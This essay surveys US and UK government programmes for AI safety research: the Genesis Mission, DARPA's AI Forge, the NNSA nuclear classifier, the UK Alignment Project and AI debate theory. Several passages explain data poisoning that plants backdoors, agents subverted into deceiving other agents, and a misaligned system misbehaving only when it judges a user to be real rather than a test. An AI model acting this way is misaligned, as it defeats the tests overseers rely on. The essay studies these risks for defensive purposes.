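The confidence ratio also requires a measurable quantity with a known minimum acceptable value. The energy of an explosion meets this requirement, but nobody has established how honest a model must be or how to measure its distance from that limit. If a laboratory applied the formula to honesty today, the result would look precise but have no clear meaning.

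A warhead also cannot recognise a test or try to get around its safety devices. The strong link works in a fire because nothing is searching for the right signal. A capable AI system might look for a way around a safeguard to reach its goal, so the safeguard has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it as well as accidents. Scientists may also study one warhead design for thirty years, while a new frontier model arrives every few weeks.

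The laboratories' organisational methods carry over to AI better than their technical ones because they do not depend on how a warhead works. An AI developer or regulator could require a named person to sign an annual assessment that lists every source of uncertainty, and ask a rival team to check it. This would not reveal what goal a model has learned, but it would make it harder to hide how little is known.

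### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Department of Energy's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting the laboratories' computers, data and instruments to AI models. The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions in the first year, and $2.5bn worth of tools and computing from partners.

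The department has adopted the administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence", and applies it even to software that simulates the electricity grid. Readers interested in alignment who search for federal projects on superintelligence will therefore find a lot of ordinary AI for science.

The $5bn figure for the Genesis Mission covers commitments across the federal government, with contributions from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), although Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to the department's "$5 billion Genesis Mission". The 297 projects cost far less. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selections in July, of which universities lead 168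 and the laboratories 87. The largest is a $60m nuclear energy project. In October the department added 12 large projects worth $159m in total, and six small ones. If every other project received the maximum for a small award, all 297 would cost about $430m, less than a tenth of $5bn.

Most of the awards are also short. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets the smaller awards at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. After six months, officials decide whether a team may compete for a three-year award, which only a small fraction will get. Although the laboratories are permanent, these awards give teams less time than an NSF grant. A team trying to work out what counts as a correct explanation of a model would have to show measurable progress within six months.

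### How many of the projects concern safety

The department invited proposals on 21 topics, divided into 99 focus areas. Five of these focus areas come closest to AI safety. Two are about reliability: trustworthy AI for scientific software and trustworthy mathematical reasoning. The other three are about security: making AI models resistant to attack, verifying where data came from, and detecting attacks as they happen. None of the five is about what goals a model has learned.

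Reliability matters to the department because its scientists want AI to write simulation code. In the call, reproduced in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, officials complain that commercial coding tools cannot yet produce the verified and reproducible results that science needs. A model that makes mistakes in a fluid-flow program is unreliable, but it may still be trying to do what the user asked.

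The titles of the winning projects show a similar pattern. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) list the projects that these two open laboratories lead or join. Together the lists contain 80 different projects, about 27% of the cohort. The table below counts a project as reliability, interpretability, evaluation or alignment research only if its title gives that as a main purpose and applies it to an AI system. Using AI to keep a particle accelerator running reliably counts as AI for science, and protecting AI from attackers counts as AI security.

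| Kind of research | Typical question | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for science | Can AI design a better catalyst or predict rainfall? | 75 |
| AI security | Can an attacker corrupt the AI or its data? | 3 |
| Reliability of AI | Is the AI's code or calculation correct? | 2 |
| Interpretability, evaluation or alignment | What is the model trying to do, and how could anyone tell? | 0 |

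Johns Hopkins University leads one of the two reliability projects, on physics code that comes with a proof of correctness. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte leads the other, CASCADE, which deals with errors by AI agents in scientific computing. The security projects trace threats to scientific data, protect AI used in time-critical experiments, and defend the AI that helps run power grids. The table counts SHIELD, a project on secure AI for licensing nuclear reactors, as AI for science, but that classification is doubtful.

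Project titles omit many details, and two laboratories' lists are not a random sample. If they were a random sample and ten of the 297 projects concerned alignment, there would be only about a 4% chance of missing all ten. Other institutions' announcements add a few projects on reliability or security. UW–Madison's *Ye is part of Genesis Mission to protect AI from cyber threats* describes work on defending the models that manage batteries, and *Department of Energy selects 5 U of A research projects* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists trustworthy AI among the University of Arizona's subjects. At least nine of October's 12 large awards are for using AI in scientific research, on subjects such as fusion, enzymes and rare-earth metals.

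The weapons side of the programme is harder to assess because the NNSA is handling the security-focused challenges separately. Its projects are missing from these lists, and some may be classified. The NSF's involvement does not fill the gap in the open research. NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, a letter inviting proposals in support of the programme, names three interests: AI for science, basic research on the programme's challenges, and training.

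### Agreements with companies

AI companies supply models and computing to the Genesis Mission, which can also fund companies. In March 2026, the department published a sample funding agreement for award winners. Its security section bars participants controlled by certain foreign countries, requires researchers to disclose foreign connections, and keeps the work inside the United States. Another clause requires award winners to follow each laboratory's safety, health, and environmental rules. These terms do not cover how AI systems behave.

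The same agreement lists "the development and deployment of self-improving AI models" among its purposes. This may mean little more than models that scientists keep retraining on new experimental results. But agent theorists have asked since at least 2013 when anyone should trust a system to improve itself. They have no general answer, and a department that funds such models has a direct interest in getting one.

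The department could also bargain for better access. The companies want to work with the laboratories' data and scientists, so the department could ask them in return to let laboratory researchers examine the internal activity of the models they use. It would need to make clear that the researchers could publish what they found about safety.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

The best-known safety project involving the laboratories' sponsor, the NNSA, is about misuse. In April 2024 the agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting to find out whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Neither side could have done this alone, because Anthropic's staff were not allowed to know which details were secret and the government could not build a filter into a commercial chatbot.

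The NNSA then wrote a shareable list of warning signs to distinguish people who might be trying to build a weapon from students, patients and energy researchers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 the company reported that, in a test on artificial examples, the classifier had caught 94.8% of worrying conversations with no false alarms and was right in about 96% of cases overall. Anthropic had also begun using it on some real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Looking at several conversations together helped to correct these mistakes.

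Although the test produced no false alarms, the classifier could still flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones in real use, because dangerous conversations are rare. If the test contained 100 harmless conversations, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if 100 out of a million real conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 30,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would need a second method to find the 95 dangerous conversations among those flagged.

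The classifier examines what a user wants from the model, so it does not show whether the model is trustworthy. But the project is a good precedent for cooperation. A public body contributed knowledge that a company could not buy, and the classifier went into use within about 16 months of the first tests.

### Security, interpretability and uncertainty research

Oak Ridge opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security among its partners. The centre studies how opponents could attack AI systems used in areas such as cybersecurity, face and fingerprint recognition, satellite imagery and nuclear non-proliferation. An attacker might alter a picture slightly to make the system misidentify it, or plant false examples in the training data. Planted examples can produce a model that behaves well until it meets a secret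 trigger. Hidden goals that arise by accident may be harder to find, because nobody has chosen a trigger.

Some laboratory research comes closer to alignment. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the internal activity of different language models in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. The comparisons could reveal differences, invisible in ordinary test scores, in how models handle new kinds of input. The CoinRun program posed the same problem. The study used small models and would be worth repeating on much larger ones.

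Livermore researchers worked with universities on *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether a model stays trustworthy when developers shrink it to save money. They tested eight qualities, including fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 largely preserved these qualities, but removing half of the weights significantly damaged them. Safety test results for the full model may therefore not apply to the cheaper version that people use.

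Other work at the laboratories uses the terms of safety research but has a different purpose. Argonne researchers have developed ways to evaluate language models as scientific assistants, as part of work on AI for science. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well a model could help people with biology laboratory tasks, partly to judge the risk of misuse. Sandia has spent decades developing Dakota, software that estimates how errors in the inputs to a simulation affect its results. An engineer can specify the range of an input such as the thickness of a pipe, but no one knows how to do this for everything users might type into a chatbot.

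### The sponsor's mission and the shortage of researchers

Critics of a larger role for the laboratories could point out that the laboratories work on what the department wants, which is energy, science and weapons. The Genesis awards support this point. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026) reports that the laboratory leads 16 projects, and highlights those on the electricity grid, nuclear plants, geothermal energy and laboratory automation. The laboratory had done interpretability research earlier, but this did not make interpretability a priority for the department.

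But the department's mission can expand to new subjects. It helped start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s because it was already studying how radiation damages genes. It has at least as direct an interest in alignment, since it is giving AI agents control of experiments and plans to use AI to help run reactors and power grids. Laboratory directors can also spend a few per cent of their budgets on research proposed by their own staff. At a laboratory with a budget of $3bn, 5% would be $150m, though alignment proposals would have to compete with those on every other subject.

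Hiring is the harder problem to solve. A clearance can take many months, and the weapons laboratories need US citizens for most classified work, while many of the country's machine-learning researchers come from abroad. AI companies also pay far more, even though contractors have some freedom over salaries. The open laboratories have fewer restrictions and can work with university groups, as Livermore did on the model trained on Frontier. Such partnerships provide expertise for a single project, but a permanent alignment programme would still need senior staff to choose the problems and judge the results.

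Funding is the easiest problem to fix. The department made $293.76m available in its March 2026 funding call. Setting aside 5% of that for alignment would have provided about $15m, more than the NSF and its donors spent in a year on the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

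## AI Forge: a research forum run by DARPA, the NSF and NIST

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House (2025) acknowledged that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and treated this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It asked DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to start a programme with the NSF and US CAISI on interpretability, control of models that may be misaligned, and robustness against deliberate attack.

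The plan also recommended that the government's next AI research strategy prioritize these subjects, and it proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It separately recommended that NIST, the Department of Energy and the NSF support the science of AI evaluation, but it included no budget for any of these proposals.

NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026. Universities lead the research, while defence and intelligence agencies describe what they need. The forum gives researchers access to frontier models and large amounts of computing. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, argued that some research needs both massive scale and deep work on a specific mission, and that neither companies nor universities can easily provide both alone.

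### How the forum works

Before any university applied to the programme, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the main problems at a workshop in January 2026. These became the 15 challenges in the programme's research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), also known as *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, told universities to expect projects costing between $750,000 and $3m "or higher" and lasting up to a year. DARPA planned to make several awards each year. The programme's official page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses and says that a nonprofit will administer the forum. GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, identifies the nonprofit as Riverside Research in *About AI Forge*.

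Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. A governing council chooses which teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who have 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council. National laboratories cannot take part, even as a university's partner, which excludes the interpretability researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

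In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5m, including salaries and overheads but not computing. DARPA has not announced a total budget. If it funded six projects a year at that limit, it would spend $9m, slightly less than the NSF and its donors spent each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating universities and no active projects. The list also had 13 entries for government bodies and none for companies. By November the forum had a second research agenda, described in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, but neither that page nor DARPA's lists any winners.

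### Why the government would pay

DARPA argues that military uses create problems that companies neglect because solving them isn't immediately profitable. For example, an AI system may have to act faster than a person can supervise it, or handle information at several classification levels without mixing them up.

This argument is narrower than the one economists make for public research. It fits some of the challenges less well than others, because companies already spend heavily on interpretability and their ordinary customers also want protection from hackers. DARPA hopes to show that neglected ideas are promising enough for companies to invest in them, since it does not want to fund the work indefinitely. AI companies similarly adopted control monitors after UK AISI had begun to study control.

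### Four of the 15 challenges

The agenda divides its challenges equally among interpretability, control and robustness. The control challenges involve keeping AI agents within set limits and correcting them when they depart from their operators' intentions.

DARPA complains that many interpretability methods show only correlation, not what caused a model's decision. Suppose a model identifies military vehicles in photographs, and a pattern of internal activity that represents snow is strong whenever the model answers "military". The model may rely on the snow because most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in snow. Or it may represent the snow without using it. A researcher can find out which by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the answer changes.

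DARPA would consider the work successful if operators could accurately predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour, including under stress. The agenda sets no pass mark, but one simple measure would be

score = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

where accuracy is how often an analyst correctly predicts the model's answer to a new picture. If the explanation raises this from 80% to 95%, the score is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, so it has removed three quarters of the analyst's mistakes. This is a demanding test, but competing explanations like those that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found in toy networks could still get the same score.

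**Tracing a failure that took many steps.** An agent that plans deliveries might send fuel to the wrong base at step 200 because it misread a message at step 40. DARPA wants to find such causes without access to the model's internals. One approach is to restore the agent's state at an earlier step and rerun it several times from there. If it usually fails when restarted from step 100 but rarely from step 20, the cause probably lies between those steps. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate a single cause among 200 steps in about eight rounds. At 20 runs per round, that is about 160 runs.

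Real cases are harder, because two events may cause a failure only in combination, and nobody can rerun the agent's interactions with people. DARPA is therefore also asking for tools that monitor agents continuously and keep records reliable enough to show who or what was responsible.

**Surviving poisoned training data.** Someone who publishes text online can plant a backdoor in a model that later trains on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough, almost regardless of model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Developers cannot realistically check every document, so DARPA wants methods that limit the damage from the poisoned ones they miss.

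Some guarantees exist for simpler systems. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi divided the training data into many parts, trained a separate model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned document enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 101 models vote 70 to 31, then 19 poisoned documents could reduce the result to 51 to 50 but could not reverse it. In general, the result is safe from m documents as long as

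2m < the winner's lead.

To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winner would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models. Each model would train on less than 0.2% of the data, far too little to produce a capable language model. DARPA would count a comparable guarantee for large models as an advance. It would also count a test that detects a backdoor when nobody can find the documents that created it.

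**Cooperating with agents that may be traitors.** An enemy who takes over one AI agent in a group can use it to deceive the others. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied a version of this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They proved that a group exchanging unsigned messages can reliably agree despite f traitors only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, so a group of ten can tolerate up to three.

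The theorem is useful only if the number of traitors stays below the limit. Ten copies of the same language model may all fall for the same trick, so an enemy who can subvert one can perhaps subvert all ten. DARPA ultimately wants groups of agents that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure. Testing could never establish this, and a proof would need assumptions about each agent's behavior that nobody knows how to justify for language models.

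This challenge overlaps with multi-agent safety, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. The challenge focuses on deliberate attacks, but agents from different developers could also cause harm together without an attacker.

### Evaluation science and agent theory

Each of the agenda's three parts ends with a challenge in evaluation science. DARPA asks how people could check scientific results from AI systems that know more than they do, a problem in scalable oversight. It also wants tests that still predict an agent's behaviour when the agent recognises it is being tested, and measures of robustness that officials could use to decide whether to certify a system. The second agenda has nine challenges and adds a fourth part on assurance, which includes checking scientific results produced by AI and keeping the evidence for a system's safety up to date.

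Agent theory has no challenge of its own. The agenda mentions goal misgeneralisation, the failure seen in the CoinRun program, and calls for ways to trace how an agent forms its goals. Its aim is better-behaved models and practical tools rather than a theory of what a goal is or when an agent should trust its successor. The second agenda includes a challenge on controlling autonomous research and development. A team could raise the successor problem there, because an AI system that does AI research may help to build the next one.

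### What DARPA's Explainable AI programme achieved

DARPA has funded interpretability research before. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to produce models that could explain their decisions without losing accuracy, and to help users understand these models well enough to know when to trust them. Eleven teams built systems for two kinds of user: analysts who sort through images and other data, and operators who supervise autonomous machines. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

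The teams tested their systems on about 12,700 people, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). Users preferred systems that gave explanations, and the explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and could make it worse when they took too much effort to understand.

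A study at Oregon State University had mixed results. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people watch an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw heat maps of what the AI was paying attention to, some saw bars for the rewards it expected, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. But the people who saw both also found the task much more tiring, and in some situations they were worse than everyone else at predicting the AI's next move.

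Later interpretability research relied less on some of the techniques the programme favoured. Heat maps lost credibility after *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some methods produced similar maps even after random weights replaced a network's learned ones. Such a map may look convincing while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

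Experiments that change a network's internal activity have held up better. With funding from the programme, David Bau and colleagues at MIT found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees. When they switched those units off, trees disappeared from the pictures. Bau now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is built for such experiments.

Interpretability researchers have mostly stopped running user studies, because they now usually explain models to each other. AI Forge brings users back into the research by calling for explanations suited to people in different jobs. It also calls for systems that check these explanations continuously, and DARPA warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful. Such checks are a real improvement on asking users which explanation they prefer.

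### Twelve months at a time

An AI Forge team has 12 months, and its lead scientist needs to spend only a fifth of her time on the project. A doctoral student who joined at the start would still have years of their doctorate left when the funding ended. The Explainable AI programme lasted four years, which was long enough to build a system, test it on people and improve it.

NSF and DARPA plan to revisit the challenges every six months, and the second agenda looks very different from the first. None of its nine challenge titles mentions poisoned training data or groups of agents, although both could fit under broader headings. Unsuccessful teams may submit a revised idea in a later cycle, but it has to match that cycle's challenges.

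Frequent revisions to the agenda make sense because AI systems change. DARPA planned the Explainable AI programme before large language models existed, and much of its work was on systems that classified images or played games. But the question of when an explanation is correct has not changed since 2017. DARPA could keep updating the models that teams study while giving the best teams several more years on that question.

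### The military as a customer

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. Such use can also improve the research, because an official who has to certify an AI system will ask for stronger evidence than a few persuasive examples. In the early 1960s the US military and the space programme similarly improved the manufacturing of integrated circuits by insisting on reliability. They bought most of the circuits made in America, at prices few others would pay.

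Customers also decide which questions are worth asking. One robustness challenge is about models that keep learning after deployment, which makes earlier safety tests less informative. The agenda "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and covers only how to secure such models. Whether anyone should use them in dangerous settings is an important question for alignment researchers, but a team could not easily propose to study it here.

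DARPA tells companies they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, so they may influence the tests their own models will have to pass. Their expertise would make the tests more realistic, but the forum needs people without a stake in the results to make the final decisions.

Secrecy looks like a smaller problem, at least for now. The request for information included a question about whether universities could handle classified work, but the rules posted on GovSignals require every project to be fundamental research. US government policy defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Teams are also expected to release what they make under a permissive open-source licence.

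AI Forge's rules restrict who can take part more than what they can publish. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can join in lesser roles if they are approved before the pitch stage. These limits will exclude some of the best candidates, as citizenship rules do at the weapons laboratories.

Access to models could also be difficult. In the first cycle, applicants had to estimate how many computing or model credits they would need. Credits for a commercial model would normally be enough to trace failures from the outside, but a team looking for the internal causes of a model's decision would need an open-weight model or a company's cooperation.

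## The UK AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project

UK AISI treats alignment as a subject in its own right. In 2025 it set up the Alignment Project, one of the largest funds ever devoted to independent alignment research. In 2026 its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team left to start a nonprofit with about four times as much money as the Alignment Project.

### A research institute inside a ministry

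The British government created the institute in 2023, at first as a £100m taskforce. Its American counterpart, US CAISI, has about $10m a year. UK AISI is a directorate of the science ministry and has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It says its structure lets it operate "like a startup".

Ordinary civil-service pay would not attract such people, so the institute adds a technical allowance. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, roughly half of which comes from the allowance. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more.

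By agreement with the companies, the institute also offers its staff priority access to their best models. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence laboratory. Few other public bodies have both access to company models and advice from the security services.

Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, explains in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute's work depends on the kind of risk. Where companies already have safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon, the staff try to break them. For control, which companies had not yet adopted, one team built simulated defences and another attacked them. Alignment is even harder to study this way because experts disagree about what the threat is.

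Alignment also competes with the institute's other subjects. At first, Irving spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest on a wide range of the institute's other research, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

Before the Alignment Project, UK AISI ran two smaller grant schemes, described in its *Grants*. Its Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 for research on AI security and safety.

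### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15m. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1m and a share of up to £5m in computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). Venture capitalists would invest in start-ups working on alignment. The first backers included Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Canadian bodies.

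This was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m (about $36m) as OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total.

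Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal, with no more than 500 words on the problem. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one applicant in 13 succeeded. The winners are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). If they shared the whole £27m, they received an average of £450,000 each.

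Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped to improve its plan and budget. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to shape. Sponsors are useful to researchers who have never considered alignment, whom UK AISI encouraged to apply. For example, a sponsor could tell an economist which alignment problem her theorem might solve.

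The grant terms are less suited to long research projects. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but not for a whole four-year doctorate. The funders pay monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

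### What the projects are about

UK AISI organised its call by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or psychologist could go straight to the questions they might answer. It deliberately chose areas it thought other alignment researchers underrated.

The table sorts eight of the 60 projects by their main approach. Three of the descriptions come from UK AISI's announcement and one from the MIT team's paper. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the projects of Benjamin Van Roy and John Duchi. The Canadian research institute Amii (2026) describes those of Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

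| Strand | Lead researchers | What they want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Chen, Kalai and Xi (MIT) | Can a person check an AI's work without a second AI to criticise it? |
| Economic theory | Bergemann (Yale) and Morris (MIT) | How do rules, information and memory affect an AI's conduct? |
| Learning theory | Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford) | Can developers predict which solution training will find? |
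| Learning theory | Van Roy (Stanford) | How can training produce a dangerously misaligned system? |
| Statistics | Duchi (Stanford) | What data does an AI need to reflect people's honest preferences? |
| Statistics | Jiang (Amii) | How can testers measure failures too rare for ordinary tests? |
| Training methods | Kong (Amii) | Can continual fine-tuning correct misalignment as it emerges? |
| Safety by design | LawZero | Can an AI answer questions without having goals of its own? |

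These eight projects may not be typical, since universities and funders choose which projects to publicise. They are still much closer to the basic problems of alignment than the NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards. Van Roy's general model of misalignment is the closest to agent theory. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works on safety by design, one of the areas that companies neglect. One component of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

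Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are experts on information design, the study of how people's choices change when someone controls what they know. Part of their project is about memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget things and cannot do the same to an employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned system gains 1 point by misbehaving with a real user but loses 9 if it misbehaves in a test. If q is its estimate of the chance that the user is real, it expects to gain from misbehaving only if

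q × 1 − (1 − q) × 9 > 0,

which means that q must be above 90%. A developer who makes 15% of all sessions tests can therefore keep the system honest, as long as it cannot tell them apart. If it remembers earlier sessions, it may learn to recognise real users and misbehave with them. Forgetting would prevent this, though it would also make the system less useful to people who want it to remember them.

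Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. An ordinary algorithm is like a ball rolling with friction over a landscape whose height represents the network's error. The ball stops in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction and keeps moving. If it explores the landscape thoroughly, a formula gives the probability of finding it in each region.

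Such a formula could help with the problem in the CoinRun experiment. If it gave a 90% chance that training would lead to running to the right instead of reaching the coin, a developer would know about the danger before training and could alter the landscape to make the other solution more likely. The Stanford team wants to find out whether this kind of steering works and whether the algorithm is practical for larger models.

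### What the companies get for their money

OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund research on whether people can trust systems like theirs. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence which projects are selected and only allows UK AISI to fund more proposals that experts have already reviewed. This is plausible for the first round, since OpenAI's grant came five months after applications closed.

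The fund's rules would allow funders more influence than that. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions take those scores into account. Limits on publication depend on the project and its funder. The NSF did not give donors to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems this kind of influence.

The Alignment Project's advisers also have ties to organisations in the field. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and the final panel was separate from the sponsors. It would be easier to judge how well these safeguards worked if the institute published which advisers and funders scored which proposals.

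The risk is small for most of these projects. A company has little reason to suppress a theorem about debate or a new training algorithm, and might well use it. It would have more reason to object to a project that compared its model's honesty with a competitor's. UK AISI does such comparisons itself and depends on the companies for the access they require, which is harder to replace than £5.6m.

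OpenAI's reasons for contributing fit the economic argument for public research. The company says AI developers have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that someone should study ideas that would matter if today's methods stop working. OpenAI pays about a fifth of the fund's cost and can benefit from all the research it supports.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Much of the alignment team's own theoretical work was about debate. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and point out flaws in each other's arguments. A person who could not have answered the question alone decides which system won, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so training should teach the systems to be honest.

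The three researchers supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose someone asks whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 20 turns, with two possible moves at each turn. The claim has the form

there is a move 1 such that, for every move 2, there is a move 3 such that … the first player wins.

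There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible games. In a debate, the AI that answers "yes" plays the first player's moves, and the AI that answers "no" plays the second player's. If the claim is true, the first AI can win whatever the other does; otherwise, the second AI can prevent it from winning. The judge needs to look at only one game of 20 moves.

The same method works for every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long that takes. A judge with little time can therefore get the right answer to any of them if both debaters play perfectly. If she had only one AI to help her, her simplest option would be to check answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a completed sudoku.

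In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that cleverer methods with one AI can also reach all of PSPACE. But his proof turns the whole computation into algebra, and nobody can do that with a person's judgement about whether a contract is fair. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, researchers treat human judgement as a black box that a protocol can consult but cannot look inside. The debate result still holds when the computation uses such a black box, but Shamir's does not.

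But perfect play may take the debaters far too long. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol that debaters can follow with a feasible amount of computing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. One AI, the prover, claims that a long procedure involving many human judgements would probably end in "yes". At each step, it states the probability of each possible result. The two AIs then jointly draw a random number to decide the result, so that neither can rig it.

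The other AI, the cross-examiner, can stop the process and dispute any of these probabilities. The judge then collects fresh human answers about that step alone. If they differ enough from the prover's figure, the prover loses. The number of answers she needs is

192 × (150K)² × log 100,

where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in the human judgements. A longer procedure does not by itself require more answers. But even if K is only 1, the formula gives about 20 million answers to a single question. Proofs often use far larger numbers than practice would require, but nobody could run this protocol with human judges as written.

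### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The cross-examiner can win only if it finds a false step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described debates in which an honest debater could not find one, because a dishonest debater had hidden the flaw too well in a long argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks right to it. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The judge cannot solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments.

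Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the second AI, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that the estimate is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

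The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which is too low to establish the conclusion. The prover gains nothing by disputing one of these figures unless it knows which step is false. If it can work that out, an estimator of similar ability should be able to as well, and would already have given that step a lower probability.

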